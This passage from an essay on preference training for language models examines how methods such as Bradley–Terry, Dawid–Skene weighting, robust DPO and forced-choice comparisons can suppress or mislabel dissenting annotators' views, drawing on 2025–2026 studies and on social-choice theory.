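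Personalised training does not use a single ranking for all users. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. A model trained on the average would be direct with everyone, whereas a personalised model can give each user the style they prefer. One way to build a personalised model is to split the reward into a part shared by all users and a part specific to each. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a test of personalised writing and prediction.

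Personalisation would make the objector's own chatbot favour answers like B, but she was objecting to what a chatbot tells *other* people, namely parents whose son flaps his hands. The parent who wants the flapping to stop would presumably get A as a personalised answer.

### Does better counting already protect minorities?

Defenders of these methods can say that it does, and they have a good case. Gârbacea argues that personalisation serves people with unusual preferences much better without serving the majority any worse. The poorer students in the Pell Grant example don't need to write an eloquent comment or find a sympathetic reader. They only have to click honestly, and a method that protects the worst-off group will teach the chatbot to mention the grant. It will do this for every prompt, at a scale no team of reviewers could match. Because clicking takes no fluency, this also answers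 much of the worry that uptake favours fluent writers.

But unlike the students, who could vote for the Pell Grant, the objector has no option that expresses her view. The methods above can give her vote more weight, protect it from being outvoted or send it to a different model, but they use only votes and perhaps a label for the annotator or her group. They can't add a third answer for her, change the question or redefine "helpful".

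If some of the pairs happened to include an answer that left harmless behaviour alone, her choices over many prompts might distinguish her from people who just like a warm tone. A group or personalised model could then learn what she cares about. This is an advantage of collecting varied answers, but it depends on someone else having thought of the alternative first.

Gârbacea's claim that nobody loses also holds best for matters like tone and level of detail, where users bear the consequences of their own preferences. The boy isn't a user of the chatbot, so the model has no reward function for him or for anyone acting on his behalf unless the developer adds one.

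Annotators who care about the result can also manipulate some counting methods. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is possible with MaxMin-RLHF and with a method that maximises the group's total benefit. With the latter, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A method can prevent such manipulation by making honesty always the best strategy, but with $k$ annotators, any such method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the achievable benefit. These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians that does much better under extra assumptions. Still, an annotator who can't object openly has some incentive to exaggerate her votes, and the developer can't easily tell exaggerated votes from sincere ones.

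### Two studies from 2026

Two studies give some idea of how much the counting method matters in practice. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions about local culture, language and politics. Three AI models each answered every question. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, gave a short reason, and could accept any number of the three answers. After the researchers removed incoherent and incomplete items, 107 questions and 963 ratings remained.

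For 85 of the questions (79%), at least two answers had the support of two participants out of three. A process that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others and exaggerate the differences in support between the answers labelled A, B and C. A was the single winner for 57 questions, B for 36 and C for 14, although they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 questions respectively.

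The figure of 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if those acceptances had been random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The counts of winners also depend on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 of the 107 questions had a tie for first place. The researchers didn't train a reward model, and Bradley–Terry training with a high penalty weight wouldn't discard the runners-up.

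The written reasons are better evidence. On a question about speaking Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two of them also accepted an answer that explained the tension between the national language and office habits, and their reasons made sense. Chua and colleagues used such reasons to interpret the votes but did not change the answers.

Participants rejected all three answers in only 6 of 321 cases. "Acceptable" is a low bar, so although a defender of counting could take the figure as a sign that people rarely find all the options bad, the objector might well have called both A and B acceptable and still thought they shared a mistake.

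Ali, Zhao and colleagues did train models for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, an AAAI-26 paper. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five AI answers to prompts about gender and rated them from 1 to 5 on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. On average, about three people rated each answer, and about 85% of the time they disagreed at least slightly.

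The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority | −0.158 |
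| Used the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority did. With all ratings kept, toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a simple yes or no. The choice between majority voting and keeping every rating affected toxicity scores more than the choice between male and female raters, since models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower than models trained on men's.

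Some of the advantage may come from having more data. If people disagree about 85% of answers, a rule that keeps only unanimous ones discards most of the dataset. But averaging also leaves only one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping everything, so quantity probably isn't the whole explanation. When one rater in three finds an answer very toxic, that rating still changes the average but not the result of a majority vote.

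The study supports the defenders in that respect, since a developer who keeps dissenting ratings may get a safer model as well as a fairer one. But Ali and colleagues had decided in advance that lower toxicity was the goal, and had defined toxicity for the participants. A participant who disagreed with that definition could only express this by choosing a number from 1 to 5.

### The five questions

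1. Can the objector state a reason? Not in ordinary preference training, where her vote is the whole record. Chua and colleagues' participants could, but the form asked them why an answer was acceptable and not whether the options were good ones.

2. Does anyone read it as an objection? Usually there is nothing to read. A distributional model can point to answers that people disagree about, and a developer might then look for the cause.

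3. What may it change? Her vote can narrow the gap between A and B, or decide which group or user gets B more often. It can't affect the options, the question or the rule.

4. Does the objector get an answer? No. She can't even tell what her vote did, because that depends on the loss, the penalty weight and everyone else's votes.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? They could. A developer who has kept the individual votes can train on them again with a different loss, which might turn B's 0.02% into 50%. All ten votes would still be about how best to stop the flapping.

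## Noise models that read a minority judgement as an error

Bradley–Terry training treats the three votes for B as a sign of what some people prefer. Developers who distrust their data can add a noise model, a statistical assumption about how often and in what way recorded judgements are mistaken. Their distrust is reasonable, since annotators who judge answers all day get tired, misread prompts and click the wrong button. But the software then needs a way to identify the mistakes, and often the only clue is that most other annotators chose differently.

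### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

The best-known noise model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with errors in patient records, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Crowdsourcing software now applies the method to labels from paid annotators. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a page of documentation for one such program, describes two steps that the program repeats:

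1. Using its current estimate of each annotator's accuracy, it works out how probable each answer is for each item.
2. Using those probabilities in place of the unknown truth, it estimates again how often each annotator is right.

The full method keeps separate error rates for each true answer, because an observer might miss an illness more often than she reports one that isn't there. When annotators choose between two answers shown in random order, one accuracy rate per annotator is enough.

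Suppose the ten annotators from the flapping example judge 100 pairs. They all agree on 60 of them. The other 40 pairs answer requests to stop some harmless habit, and on those the same three people always side against the other seven. (For this calculation, all three share the objector's view.)

The program can start from the vote shares, which give the majority's answer a 70% chance of being right on each disputed pair. That puts the accuracy of the seven at $(60 + 40 \times 0.7)/100 = 0.88$ and the accuracy of the three at $(60 + 40 \times 0.3)/100 = 0.72$. Each vote then gets a weight that depends on the annotator's accuracy $a$:

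$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The seven get a weight of 1.99 each and the three get 0.94. On a disputed pair the majority leads by $7 \times 1.99 - 3 \times 0.94 \approx 11.1$, which gives odds of about 67,000 to one that its answer is true. The next estimate puts the accuracy of the seven at almost 1 and that of the three at 0.60. The model now treats a 70–30 split as a near certainty and estimates that three people who never made a slip are wrong 40% of the time.

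Real annotators make slips. If these reduce the accuracy of the seven to 0.95, each of their votes weighs 2.94, while a vote from someone with an accuracy of 0.6 weighs 0.41. One majority vote then outweighs seven such dissenting votes. At an accuracy of 0.5 a vote has no weight, and below that its weight is negative. If the objector disagreed with the majority on 60 pairs out of 100, the program would count her vote for B as evidence for A.

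The low weight also applies to every pair she judges, including the 60 ordinary pairs, where nobody disputes her judgement, and the pairs about autism, where she may know more than the seven do.

The method is still better than majority voting when most annotators are careless. If seven annotators guess at random and three read carefully, the three will agree with one another far more often than by chance, so the program can give the guessers weights near zero and let the three decide. It cannot protect a careful minority in this way when the majority shares a view. The method suits a patient's record, where there is a fact for careful observers to converge on, but careful people may never agree on which answer is more helpful.

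Some projects remove annotators with low agreement, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Algorithms can do this without items whose answers are known in advance. OpenAI used agreement in choosing labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 would remove all three dissenters. Average agreement between pairs of annotators would rise from 81% to 100%, so the dataset would look cleaner. An annotator who knows about the threshold also has a reason to vote as she expects the others to.

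### Assuming a fixed share of flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, don't try to find out who makes mistakes. They assume that chance flips each recorded preference with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. If a share $p$ of people truly prefer A, the share of recorded votes for A will be

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

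Their method, robust DPO, builds this correction into the loss. Write $\ell(\Delta) = -\ln\sigma(\Delta)$ for the ordinary loss on a vote for A, where $\Delta$ is again the gap between the scores. The new loss for that vote is

$$\hat{\ell}(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Robust DPO subtracts some of the loss that the opposite vote would have produced, then divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed rate of flipped votes. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, averaged over random flips, the result equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped votes. An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the two loss terms and doesn't divide by $1-2\varepsilon$.

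For the seven-to-three split, the methods lead to these predictions of how many people prefer A:

| Assumed flip rate | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 62% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 58% | 100% |

At a flip rate of 0.3, robust DPO treats all three votes for B as flips. It then puts no limit on the gap between A and B, as if the developer had stored only the majority's choice. Conservative DPO moves the prediction towards 50% because it discounts the seven votes for A as well as the three for B. This helps B, but only as a side effect. With the same flip rate, conservative DPO would predict that 70% of people preferred A even if all ten did.

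Robust DPO favours the majority because it adds the same amount, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to the force of every vote, and the majority has more votes. With a flip rate of 0.1, this adds 0.125 per vote. Ordinary training balances when the model predicts 70% for A. With robust DPO, at that point the seven votes for A pull with a total force of about 2.98 and the three for B with about 2.48, so the prediction rises until the forces balance again at 75%.

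The theory assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training.

The researchers tested robust DPO on film reviews written by a small language model. They took the true preferences from a program that rates how positive a text is, then flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.88 out of 1 and robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on unflipped data. On a set of dialogues, with an assumed flip rate of 0.1, robust DPO raised the win rate of a Llama 2 model by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

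The method does recover from the kind of mistake it assumes, but in the film experiment every flipped label was an error the researchers had introduced. Researchers still test newer methods this way. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes flipping up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset at random, then testing on a "clean" set, meaning one with no flipped labels. Robust DPO slowed the damage but still got noticeably worse at high flip rates. Neither experiment resembles the objector's case, because her dissent depends on the topic and isn't random.

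### Asking the same people twice

When 30% of votes go to B rather than A, there are at least two possible explanations. Perhaps everyone prefers A but votes for B by mistake 30% of the time, or perhaps 30% of people prefer B and nobody makes mistakes. Under both explanations, a randomly chosen person votes for A with probability 0.7, and there is a 27% chance that A gets exactly seven votes out of ten. Asking 10,000 people wouldn't help tell them apart, because both predict about 7,000 votes for A. Testing them on held-out votes wouldn't help either, since those would split the same way.

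What does help is asking the same people again. If mistakes are independent, someone gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

If random error caused the disagreement, we would expect 58% of annotators to repeat their votes when asked again, compared with 100% if the disagreement were stable. Random error would lead all ten to repeat their votes only about 0.4% of the time, so it would be a poor explanation if they all did.

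The test also works when a minority includes both real disagreement and errors. Suppose that in a larger group 82% of people repeat their answers. A flip rate of 0.1 would produce this, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Putting 0.1 into the formula for $p$ above gives 75% who really prefer A and 25% who really prefer B. Most of the minority judgements would then reflect real preferences, and a developer could set the flip rate from evidence about errors instead of guessing it from the size of the minority.

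Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose routinely repeating items to test whether annotators choose consistently. They suggest placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't just remember their first choice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost another $250. That would provide enough repeats to spot unreliable annotators, but far too few to check every disputed pair.

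However, an annotator giving the same answer twice doesn't prove much on its own. One who misread the guideline will probably misread it the same way next week, while another might change her vote because she has thought harder about it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people can also apply different meanings of "helpful" with perfect consistency. If the seven judge what helps the parent and the objector judges what helps the boy, all of them will pass the consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues say that in such cases the developer should improve the question instead of modelling the disagreement. This is a statistical argument for one of the changes the objector's comment could have led to.

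Patterns across items are useful too, and don't require asking anyone twice. In the example with 100 pairs, each of the three dissenters departs from the majority on 40 pairs. If these were independent errors, all three would depart from it together on only about six pairs. They actually do so on 40, always for the same kind of request. The Dawid–Skene method can't use this pattern, because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true answer.

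An annotator's stated reason may distinguish dissent from a misclick more quickly than either method. A comment such as "Neither answer should assume the flapping must stop" could be wrong, but the annotator wrote it deliberately.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at real disagreements to see whether noise explains them. They used MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They restored the items with the most disagreement, which HelpSteer2's public release had left out. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

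They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
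| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Even the "errors" here are mistakes in the AI's answers, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others. Most of the remaining causes are matters of taste, so most dissenters in these datasets are probably more like the two people who liked B's tone than like the objector. But some pairs come close to her case. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said physical discipline isn't acceptable. Those annotators could choose an answer that rejected the premise of the request, but the objector had no such option.

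The findings make a single flip rate look implausible, but they don't show that every dissenting vote expressed a real preference. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the examples, and they agreed only moderately when they labelled new ones (Cohen's kappa was about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even when two answers differ in length, an annotator may have dissented because they weren't paying attention.

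They also trained reward models on the two datasets. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. The model therefore treated strong disagreement much more like consensus than like a tie.

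Keeping all the individual votes didn't fix this. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at distinguishing diverging pairs from agreed ones, whether they learned from the majority's choice or from every vote. A model that predicted both an average reward and a variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was just as good at predicting which answer people preferred. Predicting the spread of HelpSteer2's five-point scores raised the result to 0.65 but slightly reduced accuracy. These models find disputes better than chance, but a developer who relied on them would still miss many.

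AI judges have the same weakness. One picked a winner for 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, compared with 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that general tests of AI models leave out divisive prompts. Leaving them out is fairer to a model that gives an unpopular but reasonable answer, but the only result of finding a dispute may then be that the prompt is removed.

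### How much dissent is carelessness

Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers who want to preserve disagreement have failed to check first whether the votes express preferences, and that some don't. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that looked almost random. Other studies found that people form preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

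People who rate chatbot replies can also be inconsistent. One annotator in the PRISM dataset saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and then 15. A developer can respect different people's views without having to respect contradictory scores that one person gave the same reply.

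The researchers classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% showed no real preference and another 32% showed a preference made up on the spot. Since they picked these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't show how common the problem is. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, is a better guide. When an annotator rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in about 17% of cases, and by no more than 15 points in 71%. Most people were fairly consistent, but a developer who took every dissenting vote as a considered view would often be wrong.

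According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, so the filter would make the ratings stricter as well as more consistent.

The 18.6% figure needs careful reading. The researchers simulated verdicts by groups of five, and their filter removed half of the annotators, not just a few bad ones. In their appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts but don't give the total. They also report that keeping only the *less* consistent half flipped 11 prompts, so removing the inconsistent annotators isn't the only way to cause flips.

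"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. The measure compares how much an annotator's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. It doesn't test whether people answered the same question differently. An annotator who rates a mild question about privacy at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 can count as inconsistent even though she read both carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

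Their evidence still justifies checking for carelessness, but comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones is much fairer to dissenters than comparing them with the majority's. The objector might pass that check easily, while some of the seven might fail it if they had never thought about whether flapping is harmful and preferred A because of what came to mind that day. A noise model that measures accuracy by agreement with the majority would give all seven more weight than the objector.

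Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of the title). They reserve "error" for labels with invalid causes, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. They ask developers to publish each annotator's judgement, and suggest that AI systems record dissent as courts do when the majority decides a case but the dissenting judges publish their reasons for later courts to use.

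A dataset that followed the courts' example would keep the objector's comment, which no noise model does. Somebody would still have to reconsider the objection later, as a later court does with a dissent. The objector may also understand the guideline and think it is wrong, and it's unclear where she would then belong in Xu and colleagues' scheme, which attributes legitimate disagreement to ambiguous tasks and human subjectivity.

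### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? Neither the Dawid–Skene method nor robust DPO has any place for one, although a reason is often the best evidence that a dissenting vote isn't a slip.

2. Does anyone read it as an objection? The software treats her votes as errors, and the more steadily she objects, the less accurate she appears. A person who reviewed low-scoring annotators before removing them might notice the pattern.

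3. What may it change? It mainly changes her own weight, or whether she stays on the project. Ghafouri and colleagues do recommend using the results of consistency checks to revise instructions and criteria, and a developer who did so could end up changing the question or the rule.

4. Does the objector get an answer? No. If the project removes her, she may learn that her agreement was too low, which tells her nothing about her reason.

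5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? The Dawid–Skene program does so constantly. Each time it lowers its estimate of her accuracy, it also lowers the weight of every vote she has already given.

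## Who chooses the options that people compare

The ten annotators who voted on the answers about the flapping did not choose which two answers to compare, and no weighting of their votes changes that. Families in San Francisco had a similar problem with schools. From 2011, the school district had them rank the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as the number of seats allowed. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use this system to show how much a ranking leaves out.

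Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, but parents who thought none of them good enough for their child could still only rank them. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create good programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods and protect local children's access to them, so that they wouldn't have to leave their communities for a decent school. Parents couldn't express that demand by ranking the 72 schools.

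The rankings could also make the results look better than they were. The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most eligible children got their first choice. Many still ended up in under-served schools, because the better ones were out of reach or unappealing for other reasons. Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated by race and income even if every child in the city had got their first choice.

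### How the form limits what people can say

Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), followed this up with 27 interviews with parents and staff in San Francisco and Oakland. They call the structure in which people have to express what they want a "preference language". It consists of the things people can judge, such as schools or their locations, and a way to prioritize them, such as a ranking, a choice between pairs or a set of weights. Clicking on A or B is about the smallest preference language possible.

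They compare preference languages on three properties, including expressiveness, the range of needs that people can communicate. One parent in Oakland used to walk her son to school because the bus took so long. A family without a car might rank the nearest school first and submit the same list as a family who loved the school. A district that wanted more poor children in its better schools might then assume that parents hadn't heard of those schools and send out leaflets, when it should have been running buses.

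Parents have to work to express their needs in the required form. A single mother in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to apply and what to look for in a school. A more detailed form would let parents say more but take longer to fill in, which would be hardest on the parents with the least time.

The third property, collectivism, is how far adding up individual preferences can achieve shared goals. Many of the parents supported integrated schools in principle, but each could only rank schools for their own child.

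A longer ranking wouldn't fix this. With ten children and three schools, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to assign the children. A family could rank all of them without saying that all three schools are bad.

A sample of 27 people, recruited mainly through parenting groups, community organisations and acquaintances, can't show how common each difficulty is, but even a small sample can show that a ranking has no place for a complaint about the whole list. The families also had other ways to complain. The parent council made its demand in public, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system after widespread dissatisfaction and clear evidence that it wasn't meeting the district's goals. Annotators who dislike their options usually have no similar body to complain to.

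### Power over the agenda

Political scientists once measured power mainly by seeing who won contested decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this misses a second face of power, the ability to keep issues from coming up for decision at all. They describe a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects that nobody will support him. The minutes would show no vote that he lost. The ten votes about flapping likewise show no defeat for an answer that leaves the flapping alone, because nobody could vote for one.

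Even when every option gets a hearing, the order of comparison can decide the result. Suppose thirty people compare A, B and a new answer C, which asks what the flapping does for the boy. They form three groups of ten:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose raters compare three answers in pairs, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 20 to 10. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In a knock-out contest between these answers, the one that enters last always wins. If A meets B first, A goes through and loses to C. Likewise, A wins if B meets C first, and B wins if C meets A first.

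Preference training isn't a knock-out contest, but the choice of pairs can have the same effect. Say annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Bradley–Terry training then fits a gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for each pair, which puts A 1.39 above C. The model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, though only a third do. Leaving out A against B would put B on top, and leaving out B against C would put C on top. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, the scores would tie. (Adding options can change the winner too, as the clumsy copies of B did under Borda counting.)

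Cycles may be uncommon. Gerry Mackie re-examined well-known examples from real politics in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that most weren't cycles. But whoever controls the agenda can influence the outcome without one. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal consider a setter who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, such as a public budget. If the voters reject it, they get a fixed fallback.

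If a voter's ideal budget is 50 and the fallback is 20, she will accept any budget up to 80, which is as far above her ideal as the fallback is below it. A setter who wants to spend as much as possible can therefore propose 80 (or 79, to be safe) and get it. In general, a voter with ideal point $m$ and a lower fallback $q$ will accept up to $2m - q$. The setter can get more when the fallback is worse for the voter. With a fallback of 45 the setter could get only 55, but with a fallback of 0 the voter would accept 100.

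An answer to the parent can fall anywhere on a scale from 0, if it leaves the flapping alone, to 100, if it is entirely about stopping it. If the objector's ideal is 20 and she has to choose between answer A at 95 and answer B at 85, she votes for B, which is 65 points from her ideal. Romer and Rosenthal's setter has to propose something that beats the fallback, but a forced choice has no fallback to limit how far both answers can be from her ideal.

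A "neither" button would give her a fallback of sorts, but its value depends on what the developer does next. If the developer just deletes the item, the chatbot will keep answering such parents as it does now. If it already writes answers like A, she will still get the 95 she rejected.

### When a model writes the options

In AI training, the developer usually draws several answers to a prompt from the same model, with some randomness, and shows them to annotators. The options therefore resemble what the model already tends to write, rather than a set that someone chose deliberately.

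Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much this leaves out. (This team, mostly at Meta, is not the one that studied diverging preferences.) In their example, someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, nobody can tell from the comparisons that some people wanted a religious one.

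The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the survey. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one from the middle. They focused on two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

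In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales, and the countries looked similar. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models scored towards the secular and self-expression ends, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people. Of the sets of four answers drawn separately from one model, on average only 15% contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival one. Raising the randomness setting varied the wording but did not reliably vary the values.

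The 41% figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer. Participants did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, when random choice would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually duplicated one end of a scale and so tilted the options. But a defender of ordinary sampling could fairly reply that people often preferred the model's usual answer even when they had alternatives. With the default choices included, people's scores leaned towards self-expression but were still balanced between traditional and secular values. A large minority seems to want answers that models rarely offer, and many others are content with the usual ones.

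As a remedy, the researchers prompt one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing the four separately. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

They also tested whether a model could learn more from such sets. An AI judge picked the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. The judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the results for a small Llama model after training that included DPO. A figure of 50% means the trained model's answers fitted the value no better than the original's.

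| Target value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Prompting one model for variety worked better than drawing on 21 models. Because the same AI judge picked the training answers and marked the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from a set of options, not whether people would like the trained model. In one exception, varied answers still left the small model at 43% for survival values when the researchers put ten examples in its prompt instead of training it.

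They used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators chose among four answers to fixed prompts and to their own prompts, so they had some control over the topics but none over the first set of answers. The instructions mention a "reject" button, but only for faults in the chat or the software.

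Varied sampling might have helped the objector, since a model writing for diverse values could easily produce an answer that treats flapping as harmless. This widens the range of views that can be counted, but the researchers decided that the answers should vary by values, and she still depends on the model to produce the answer she would choose.

An earlier stage of the project came closer to taking up dissent. In a pilot with about 200 people from each country, participants could describe another answer if they liked none of those offered, and they wrote their own answers to four more prompts. The researchers sorted these responses by the values they reflected and used the results to choose which scales to focus on in the main survey. Responses from roughly 1,000 people therefore helped determine the options that 15,000 others saw.

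### Six people who reject both answers

Suppose ten annotators compare A and B. Three think A is good and one thinks B is good. The other six think a parent should get neither, but if they have to choose, five pick A as less bad and one picks B.

| | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 8 | 2 | not available |
| With a "neither" option | 3 | 1 | 6 |

From the forced choice, a reward model learns a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and predicts that 80% of people prefer A. The developer sees more agreement than in the original seven-to-three split, although most of the annotators think both answers are bad. (Six in ten is an extreme case, since Chua and colleagues' participants hardly ever rejected every answer.)

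Adding a "neither" button changes the reward model very little if the developer discards the "neither" votes. The remaining votes split three to one, which gives a reward gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and a predicted preference of 75% for the more popular option. The developer can still see how many people rejected both options.

It would be better to treat "neither" as a third option with a score of 0. In the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, each option's share of the votes is proportional to $e^{r}$, so

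$$r_A = \ln\tfrac{3}{6} \approx -0.69, \qquad r_B = \ln\tfrac{1}{6} \approx -1.79.$$

Both answers now have negative scores, which the forced choice could never have produced. If A and B were the only answers the chatbot could write, this wouldn't affect its behaviour, because its choice between them depends only on the gap in their scores, which is still 1.10. If it could also write an answer that scored 0, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would make A about 1,000 times less likely relative to that answer.

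"Neither" votes therefore push the chatbot away from A and B without giving it a better answer, which somebody still has to supply. What the chatbot says instead depends on how the reward model scores answers that nobody has compared, and the result could be worse than A. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem when they trained models with a weak penalty on sets of similar answers. Some of the models collapsed into refusals, or wrote "no" in reply to almost everything.

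### Ways to open up the options

A "neither" option by itself only adds another category to count. It can lead to uptake if the developer has someone respond to those votes. For example, when three or more annotators out of ten choose "neither", an editor could read their comments and decide whether to commission a third answer. HelpSteer3-Preference offers the option without this follow-up, and a single "neither" vote deletes the pair. Tired annotators may click "neither" to avoid a hard comparison, but requiring a one-sentence reason would discourage that and give the editor something to read.

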